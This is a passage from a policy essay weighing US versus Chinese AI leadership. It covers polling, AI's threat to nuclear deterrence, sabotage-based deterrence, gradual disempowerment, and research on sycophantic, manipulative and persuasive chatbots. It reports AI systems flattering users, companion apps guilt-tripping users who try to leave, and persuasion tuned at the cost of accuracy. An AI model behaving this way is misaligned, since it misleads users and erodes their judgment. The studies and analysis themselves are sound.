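| Have a favourable view of it (Pew, 2026) | 36% | 46% |
| Say it interferes in other countries' affairs (Pew, 2026, 17 middle-income countries) | 75% | 45% |

The figures for favourable views come from *Global opinion shifts towards favouring China over the US, poll finds* (The New York Times), and those on interference come from *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Pew Research Center, 2026). *China and Xi are seen more favorably than the US and Trump* (Tang, 2026) reports that Laura Silver of Pew linked the decline to the outbreak of the Iran war and also mentioned Greenland, Venezuela and Gaza.

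These polls show a loss of trust in America more than enthusiasm for China. In 45% of the countries that Gallup surveyed, more people disapproved than approved of each power. Gallup reported separately that approval of the United States fell by at least ten points in 18 NATO countries, while approval of China rose by that much in only three of them. Opinion can recover quickly. Approval of American leadership was 49% in 2009, the first year of Barack Obama's presidency.

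Location also seems to matter, as people in some countries near one great power prefer the more distant one. Canadians and Mexicans now prefer China, while people in India, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines prefer the United States. People in several other Asian countries prefer China, but the pattern suggests that some of China's popularity comes from having less power to bother people far away. America still has the better reputation for how it treats its own citizens, though its advantage has shrunk. In Sweden, the share of people who think the US government respects personal freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026.

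### Why China's shorter list may mislead

China has interfered far less than America with governments on other continents since 1949, but it has also been far less able to. The number of times a country intervenes depends on how many opportunities it has and how often it takes them. The United States intervened in 81 of 937 elections, or about 9%. A country that could influence only 50 elections and intervened in five would have a much shorter list but a slightly higher rate, 10%. Nobody can calculate China's rate. Levin told WLRN that China had also intervened in elections, but he left it out of his dataset because he had no comparable records of its secret operations.

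Some invented probabilities show how little a short list proves. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that China is restrained or ambitious. A restrained country would have a short list 95% of the time. An ambitious but weak one might have a short list 70% of the time, because it rarely gets the chance to intervene. After seeing a short list, this person should believe that China is restrained with a probability of:

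0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

If China had been as powerful as America, an ambitious China might have had a short list only 10% of the time, and the same calculation would give about 90%.

China has often used its advantages over other countries. It took control of Tibet by force in 1950 and crushed an uprising there in 1959. In 1979 it invaded Vietnam to punish it for overthrowing Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government. The war lasted about a month and killed tens of thousands of people. China has also seized reefs and islands in the South China Sea, killed 64 Vietnamese sailors there in 1988, and rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims. It has restricted trade with Norway over a Nobel prize, with South Korea over a missile defence system, and with Australia over a call for an inquiry into Covid's origins. In October 2025 it announced controls, much like America's chip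 rules, on foreign products containing its rare earths, then suspended the controls for a year.

The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually by compromise, and often accepted less than half of the disputed land. Many of the neighbours it settled with were weaker. China's behaviour near home therefore doesn't support a prediction of unlimited conquest, but it gives small countries little reason to expect better treatment from a dominant China than from a dominant America.

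For someone who lives in neither country, whether the American record narrows the gap between a US-led and a China-led outcome depends on what China would do with the same power. If American coercion lowers the invented value of a US-led outcome from 0.8 to 0.65, and a dominant China would coerce nobody abroad, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and the tolerable added risk from racing falls from 13.3% to 11.4%. If China would instead coerce other countries just as much, and its invented value of 0.3 did not already allow for this, that value falls to 0.15. The gap then stays at 0.5, and the tolerable risk rises to almost 17%.

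### Whether restraint came from values, a rival or voters

If the United States had a decisive lead, only its leaders' values or opposition at home could restrain it. Comparing its conduct when it had stronger and weaker rivals gives some idea of how effective those checks would be.

| Period | Rival | American conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America, 1898–1933 | None in the region | Repeated invasions and occupations |
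| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | A Soviet Union with a huge army but no bomb | No nuclear ultimatum, and large gifts of aid |
| Rest of the Cold War | A nuclear-armed Soviet Union | Voluntary alliances in Europe, mostly secret interventions elsewhere |
| 1991 to about 2010 | None | New NATO members that had asked to join, and the invasion of Iraq |
| 2025–26 | China, but with little power to protect Iran or Venezuela | A war, a raid and pressure on allies |

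Latin America offers the strongest evidence against relying on American values for restraint. The United States occupied the Dominican Republic for eight years after demanding reforms to reduce its government's debt, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. No great power forced the United States to stop such occupations. President Franklin Roosevelt renounced armed intervention in the region in 1933 and withdrew the marines from Haiti the next year, partly because occupations were expensive and unpopular. Unchecked American power has therefore varied between restraint and aggression.

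Having a rival made American conduct better in some ways and worse in others. Fear of the Soviet Union discouraged open war, but on O'Rourke's account it also motivated most of the covert operations. It helped produce the Marshall Plan and NATO as well. A decisive lead would remove some motives for coercion, but also much of the reason to be generous. In 2025, Trump's administration closed America's main foreign aid agency, which it accused of waste, even though China was offering money to many of the same countries.

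Voters and Congress have ended wars, most clearly in 1973, when Congress cut off money for American combat in Indochina after more than 50,000 Americans had died there. They take less interest in secret operations. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* reports surveys in which citizens of countries such as the United States did not object to their own government interfering in foreign elections.

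The Iran war is the latest test of this check. By 19 November Congress had voted on war powers resolutions 21 times, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026). In June a resolution passed both chambers for the first time, but it was largely symbolic and the war continued. The war had raised oil prices and probably contributed to the Republicans losing their majorities in the midterm elections. The outgoing Senate still rejected another resolution two weeks after the elections, by 51 votes to 48. The new Democratic majorities will have more ways to press Trump to end the war, including control over its funding, but they will take office more than ten months after it began.

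Voters objected partly because the war had become expensive for them. In his letter to Congress, Trump emphasised that the strikes had used no American ground troops. If AI and robots let a president fight without American casualties, and American weapons were good enough to keep shipping safe and wars short, fewer voters would have a personal reason to object. Foreigners' safety would then depend more on whether Americans cared about them.

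Ikenberry's work suggests that membership in institutions that give other countries a say can also restrain a leading country. Such commitments are most believable when the country makes them while it still needs partners, so an American promise to share the benefits of AI or to leave other governments alone would be more credible before the United States had a decisive lead than after. The United States has recently moved in the other direction, withdrawing from 66 international organisations in January 2026.

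## Whether an American AI lead would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents

Neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons when the United States attacked them in 2026. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads, and Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that America and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic power but little ability to coerce it. If AI let America disarm countries like North Korea, it would remove one of the firmest limits on what a president can do abroad.

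That limit comes from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that has it doesn't need to match a rival's army or economy to deter it, because it can still destroy some of the rival's cities. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state's survival better than its lesser interests, and they don't prevent sanctions, spying or small wars.

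An attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying all of a rival's weapons first, cutting them off from the people who give the orders, intercepting the missiles that survive, or combining these methods.

### Destroying the weapons first

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better computers and sensors were making hardening and hiding less effective. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and one warhead's failure did not affect the other's chance of success, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two in 2017. The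 estimates come from unclassified models, but they suggest that silos had become vulnerable before advanced AI existed.

Submarines are much harder to destroy because an attacker has to find them first. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI to make a global search affordable by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake that a submerged submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Once a submarine was found, underwater drones would have to follow it.

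Current drones have little endurance and struggle to communicate without revealing themselves. Some sensors would have to be placed in waters where the rival could sabotage them, and a cheap loudspeaker playing recorded submarine noise could draw drones away. The attacker would also have to destroy every submarine at nearly the same time, since one can carry up to 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cited a study in which Tom Stefanick predicted that missile submarines would remain reliable for at least 20 years.

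At times during the Cold War, according to Lieber and Press, America trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads on land, and it later built quieter submarines and kept them closer to home.

AI is a more immediate threat to mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States already collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training software to recognize them. Crews have usually moved launchers at night or under cloud, but radar satellites work in both conditions. Crews can still use tunnels, netting over roads and decoy trucks, none of which requires advanced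 AI. Even after a launcher is found, it may move before a missile arrives.

Fearon's strongest objection to a disarming strike is that nobody can rehearse one. An AI system might report that it had found every Chinese launcher, but a president could test the claim only by attacking. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that some of the calculations needed to combine the sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy would not go that far, and the history of AI supports his caution. Even if AI solved the calculations, the problem of testing would remain.

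### Disabling the chain of command

America's nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. AI would do little to make some of the similar parts in other countries more vulnerable. For example, some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. An attacker may already know where these bunkers are, but their depth would protect them even from a direct nuclear hit.

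Cyberattacks are the hardest part to assess. Governments keep nuclear networks apart from the internet and maintain backups on different software, but they also keep the details secret, so outsiders can't judge how well this works. Two months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos, Pimpale still thought AI was unlikely to take over a warning system outright but might confuse or delay one. A delay of a few minutes could be enough to stop a country from launching its missiles before an incoming strike hit their silos.

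A state can also prepare for losing its leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if it detected signs that an attack had destroyed the leadership. Such arrangements make a first strike less attractive, but a false signal could set off a war.

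### Golden Dome and the cost of interception

In May 2025 Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a missile defence system for the whole United States. Its most contested part, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), is a fleet of satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. Scoles points out in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that no such fleet exists yet.

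Golden Dome's first phase focuses more narrowly on deterring a strike meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue nation, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that work was continuing in November with money from the 2026 budget. But *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) cites an expected price of $1 trillion, partisan disputes and the programme's close association with Trump as threats to its survival.

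Stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack would be far harder. Long-range missiles travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour, alongside decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could make it cheaper to intercept a missile than to build one. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. That would require a hundredfold price cut, but he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by only about a factor of ten, which would bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's $1 million.

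Even a tenfold fall in costs looks demanding on his own evidence. At the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from making and assembling components. Some of it might, because a $100,000 device that measures a satellite's orientation can have parts worth only a few thousand dollars.

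Another disadvantage of interceptors in orbit is that they circle the Earth constantly, so only a few are close enough to reach a missile in the minutes after launch. If one in 100 is in range, the defender has to buy 100 for each missile it wants to stop, which would cost $10 million even at $100,000 each. Real long-range missiles cost far more than Pimpale's $1 million, which helps the defender, but a rival can launch many at once from the same area to overwhelm the few interceptors overhead.

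Russia has been looking for ways round American defences since 2002, when the United States left the treaty that limited them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the peace research institute SIPRI, report that Russia claimed to have tested two such weapons in October 2025, the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik. Russia said Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres, after several catastrophic failures in earlier tests. China tested a system in 2021 that may be able to put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down from an unexpected direction. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing". A country with no such weapons might try to smuggle a small nuclear device into an American port.

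### How few warheads need to survive

Some simple arithmetic shows how well an attack would have to work. Suppose that a state has 600 warheads, that an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one first, and that missile defence has a 90% chance of stopping each survivor. Each warhead then has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% chance of landing, so about three land on average. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none lands is:

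0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, which raises the average number that land to 3.1 and lowers the chance that none lands to 4.5%. The attacker would need a 99% success rate at each stage to have a 94% chance that none lands.

In practice, failures tend to be correlated. A satellite that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same type, and a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. The table uses the same percentages for 620 warheads and varies only how the failures are correlated.

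| How failures happen | Average number landing | Chance that none lands | Typical number landing otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each warhead | 3.1 | 4.5% | 3 |
| The first strike works completely or not at all | 3.1 | 95% | 62 |
| The strike and the missile defence each work completely or not at all | 3.1 | 99.5% | 620 |

When failures are correlated, the attacker is much more likely to escape unharmed, but the disaster is much worse if it doesn't. Correlation also makes the attacker's confidence more dangerous, because the 95% is an estimate for an untried operation, and if it depends on one mistaken assumption, the error affects every warhead at once.

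China might also be unable to launch its whole arsenal quickly. Kristensen and Korda think that China had at most about 34 warheads deployed with its forces and the rest in storage. If 34 warheads fail independently, there is an 84% chance that none lands. Some stored warheads would probably survive too, but China would have to load them onto missiles while under attack.

Even three warheads could kill millions of people, so most academic theorists think that a strike that left a rival with only three would still be madness. American policy has long included "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is much less terrible than losing 20. A government that reasons this way might take greater risks in a crisis if AI improved its chances of limiting the damage, even if it didn't believe it could disarm its rival completely.

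### Dangers before any capability exists

A rival could act before it has proof that America can disarm it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about AI's progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the nuclear risks that governments take. Those beliefs could easily be wrong. A rival could see thousands of new satellites, but a breakthrough in analysing existing images might leave no visible trace. China could not then know whether its launchers were still hidden.

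China could respond to an American AI lead by building more nuclear weapons, as it is already doing. According to the Pentagon, it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new fields of silos. It is also developing the ability to launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. Its satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Its build-up began before Golden Dome and probably has several causes, but an American AI lead would give China another reason to continue.

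Launch on warning protects silos but leaves leaders very little time to think. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave China's leaders about six minutes after the alert. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. China plans to check its satellites against ground radar, which makes such errors less likely. Other precautions also carry risks. Mobile launchers that drive faster crash more often, and letting local commanders launch missiles without orders from the capital increases the number of people who could make a mistake.

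A frightened state might instead attack the AI project. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. An attack on AI could target data centres, power stations, chip factories or researchers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

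Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist whose paper appears alongside Fearon's, doubts that China would necessarily attack. Its leaders might be content to copy American advances and put them to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control AI built by a private company. Copying becomes less attractive as the American lead grows, because it works only if China has time to catch up.

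### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang try to make this danger a source of stability. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang used to run Scale AI. They reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that China would not wait for the United States to finish it.

They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that might give a rival permanent dominance or escape its makers' control. A power would start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and use missiles only later, if at all. Knowing this, no power would try for dominance.

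Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are easy to attack. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground and would push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies could still get in. To keep the threat from causing a war, they want governments to agree on what each kind of attack means and to build data centres far from cities. Inspectors could also help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. These inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a project broke the rules.

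The plan depends on recognising a dangerous project in time. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a data centre that serves customers one week can train a much better model the next. Mueller expects outsiders to find AI progress hard to monitor. A government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early, because a rival that already has a sufficiently capable system can keep using it. If an intelligence explosion lasted only a few months, governments might have almost no time to act.

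Secret sabotage is also a poor basis for deterrence. A government that can't tell who sabotaged its project can't retaliate, so governments may sabotage each other's projects freely. They may also mistake ordinary failures for attacks. An open missile strike would be easy to attribute, but it would be an act of war between nuclear powers. Sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as a model, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 but didn't end the programme. China would have far more targets to disable than America would, because America has a much larger share of the world's AI computing capacity.

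Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, would tie threats to safety standards that governments had agreed on beforehand, and reserve force for extreme violations. A government would then know which projects might provoke an attack, whereas under MAIM it would have to guess what its rival feared. But his approach needs an agreement and inspections, which America and China do not have. Until they have both, MAIM is more useful as a warning about how a race could end in war than as a plan for preventing war.

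### How an American lead differs from a Chinese one

A Chinese lead in AI would threaten American forces by the same methods, but China would start further from success. The table applies the original 95% and 90% figures to the warheads that Kristensen and Korda estimate each country had deployed in January 2026, again assuming that failures are independent.

| Country | Deployed warheads | Average number landing | Chance that none lands |
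|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 9.0 | 1 in 8,000 |
| United States | 1,770 | 8.9 | 1 in 7,000 |
| France | 280 | 1.4 | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 0.6 | 55% |
| China | 34 | 0.2 | 84% |

The same percentages can't apply to every country. America would probably do better than the table suggests, because more than half of its deployed warheads are on submarines that can reach the open ocean directly. China has six missile submarines to America's 14, and generally keeps them in waters near home, where it can protect them but America knows to look for them. An American lead is therefore more likely than a Chinese one to make the other side fear for its deterrent, at least until China's arsenal grows.

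If a Chinese AI lead did undermine nuclear deterrents, it would expose more countries than an American lead would. The United States promises to defend Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, and several of these countries might build their own nuclear weapons if they thought China could disarm the United States. China has only one treaty ally, North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons.

An American lead could also make allies more dependent on Washington. Britain draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, so France is the only American ally in NATO with a fully independent deterrent. This dependence would matter if a president again threatened an ally's territory, as Trump did with Greenland. France and Britain agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, partly because they were unsure of American protection.

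If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents will survive, neither the United States nor China could use an AI lead to rule the other. A group that captured the American government could still do terrible things at home and to countries without nuclear weapons, but it could not safely conquer China or Russia. A China-led transition would also be less bad for Americans, which weakens the case for racing.

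If Pimpale is right, the leading country could gain much more, and the country behind would have more reason to attack early. Much of that danger would come from the race itself, so it counts towards the added risk. The earlier invented example had a tolerable risk of 13.3%. If an American sprint raised the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war by five percentage points, that would use up more than a third of the tolerable risk, even before counting the risk of losing control of AI.

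## Whether American market incentives would weaken human judgment

A US-led transition could go badly even if nuclear deterrence holds and nobody seizes the American government. Competing companies would supply the AI that people use to work, find information and talk through their problems. Citizens would keep their legal freedoms, but products built to hold their attention could shape what they want, believe and decide.

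This matters in the long run because the argument from liberty assumes that a free society can discover that its values are wrong. People can only do that if they hear objections and take them seriously, and no law against censorship can guarantee that they will. A slave owner in 1780 with an adviser who agreed with everything he said would have found abolitionists easier to ignore. If a society stopped reflecting shortly before lock-in, it might keep its mistakes for a very long time.

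### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues' warning about institutions that no longer need people covers the economy, the state and culture. So far, companies have needed people as workers and as customers with wages to spend. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers. Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, so ideas that ruined their followers have tended to die out. AI could replace people in all three areas, and if people lost influence in one, they would find it harder to defend their influence in the others.

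Only some of these pressures come from markets.

| Area | Pressure from markets | Pressure that would remain in a planned economy |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | A company that keeps human workers loses customers to cheaper rivals | Planners also want more output, and AI may plan better than they do |
| Culture | Companies earn more when people use their products more | Governments want to persuade people, and many would choose AI company anyway |
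| State | Companies lobby against limits on AI | Military rivalry rewards automation, and rulers need citizens less |

The argument about the state depends least on markets. Governments that live on oil revenue can often neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them, and a government that lived on AI revenue could do the same, whoever owned the data centres. Market incentives matter most to the argument about culture, because companies competing for users have a commercial reason to maximise the time people spend with a chatbot, and a planner doesn't. That incentive also exists in China, where AI companies compete fiercely for users and one of them, MiniMax, runs the popular companion app Talkie.

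*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* doubts that everyone would lose influence if AI were reliably under human control. People would still own the companies and could tax any income that went to AI. AI might produce most culture, but people would choose what to consume, and would copy people who were visibly flourishing rather than people harmed by addictive products. Leaders could ask truthful AI to warn them if they were losing control. The essay therefore expects these pressures to concentrate power in a small elite. It puts the chance that all humans lose out despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

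Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens problems but omit feedback that corrects them. People who dislike what AI is doing to their society can organise, and many past trends reversed when people organised against them.

Both replies assume that people can still recognise what is happening to them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state through culture, so damage to culture would spread to both. The essay that doubts the theory also describes how its own answer could fail. In that scenario, sellers offer AI that flatters users ever more subtly, customers care less and less about the truth, and most people dismiss studies showing that their AI misleads them. This is more plausible if people already prefer flattery.

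### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. People who used the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. Because users rated the flattering answers higher, a company that trains its models on customers'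 approval may end up with models that flatter.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more likely to flatter users when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model. Users soon posted examples of the new version praising absurd business plans and supporting a decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it.

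Flattery seems to do less harm over several weeks than these examples suggest. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or with none. People with the flattering model were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and were no less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not increase how much participants blamed the other person in a conflict.

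Sycophancy can also affect beliefs without praise. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used a standard GPT model became about five points more confident in their guesses, because a model can be helpful by supplying examples that fit what the user already thinks. Random examples showed people numbers that didn't fit. The effect was small, but a person who consults such a model about politics every day would rarely see examples that challenge their views.

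### Companions and dependence

Companies can also keep users by making AI seem like a friend. An audit cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. The tactics significantly increased use.

The best trial of how such designs affect people is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of one model to make five versions, from cold and formal to eager for friendship, and assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was four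 points, yet people given the friendlier versions were sadder at the end of conversations than those given the colder ones, and more of them wanted AI companionship in future.

About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. The friendlier versions produced one extra case for every 23 people. At that rate, 100 million users would mean about 4 million extra cases, though the condition is much milder than clinical addiction. Moderately friendly models created the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of friendliness. But the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being.

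Other trials also found little overall harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either using the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. After three weeks, the chatbot had made no significant difference to its users' social health or relationships. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming.

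*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, but neither made a significant difference. An early version of the paper reported that voice chatbots left people slightly less lonely, but the revised version drops this claim. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, though they may have used it more because they were already becoming lonelier. The trial also had no comparison group without AI.

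The same doubt applies to the research described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which found lower well-being among people with few social ties who turned to AI companions for emotional support. But *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term. The meta-analysis found no significant long-term effect, but few of the trials followed participants for more than eight weeks.

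Ordinary assistants may matter more than companions because far more people use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and met more people in person. Their mood and broader well-being did not change. Guingrich and Graziano's much smaller trial could easily have missed an effect of this size.

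Some participants in the study by Zhao et al. said they had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to AI. This result bears most directly on reflection. A colleague may explain how to do something and then ask why anyone would want to do it, and people miss many such objections if they stop asking one another for help. But the study measured loneliness and social contact, so the effect on judgment is still a guess.

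### Persuasion and advertising

A company can sell its influence over users who trust it. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions alone made it up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, which weakens Rozenshtein's worry about governments sending each citizen a different message.

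Persuasion can also improve judgment. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which gave them evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Whether persuasive AI helps people think therefore depends largely on who decides what it argues for.

Advertising gives AI companies a commercial reason to favour advertisers. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and keep conversations private from advertisers. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements people see in many countries, including the United States.

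Separate, labelled advertisements are much less worrying than paid opinions inside an answer. In 2024, Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested 179 people with a chatbot that worked products into its replies. Participants struggled to notice the advertising and preferred the answers that contained it. OpenAI has promised to keep advertising out of its answers, but that promise may not last if keeping it costs the company more money every year.

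### What competition can correct

Defenders of the market can point out that customers may leave. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because users complained, without a regulator's order. Companies also compete for trust. When OpenAI announced its advertisements, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude and bought Super Bowl commercials to publicize the promise.

Not everyone wants a flattering model. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled models, 54.6% chose the flattering one, and the rest chose a model that stayed neutral or challenged them. In the British trial, people liked the colder versions more as the weeks passed. A company that measures satisfaction after a month might therefore build a less flattering product than one that measures it after a single conversation.

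Competition works less well when customers can't see the harm or don't object to it. A person whose adviser never contradicts him has no obvious reason to look for another. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old one for paying customers within days and kept it until February 2026. Having several suppliers also helps less if they all train on users' approval. Cheng and colleagues found flattery across the models they tested, including Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

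Still, having many imperfect suppliers protects independent thought better than having a single official view. Someone who distrusts ChatGPT can ask another model, read a book that criticises it or join a campaign against it. These options allow a minority to reflect and later persuade others, though they don't make people reflect. A government that removes these options does more damage than a product that makes people less inclined to use them.

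### Rules for AI companions in both countries

China has proposed stricter limits on some of these products than the United States has. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that would bar companies from designing human-like AI services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026.

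| Subject | California | New York | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders during long use | Every three hours, for users the company knows are minors | Every three hours, for everyone | After two hours, for everyone |
| Users who mention suicide | The company must refer them to crisis services | The same | A human must take over the conversation |
| Users who want to leave | No rule | No rule | The service must not obstruct them |
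| Political content | No rule | No rule | Must not threaten national security or spread rumours |

The Chinese rule on leaving would ban the manipulative goodbyes that the audit found. California's legislators considered banning unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but dropped the ban from the final law. The state lets people who are harmed sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas Chinese users would depend mainly on officials to enforce the rules.

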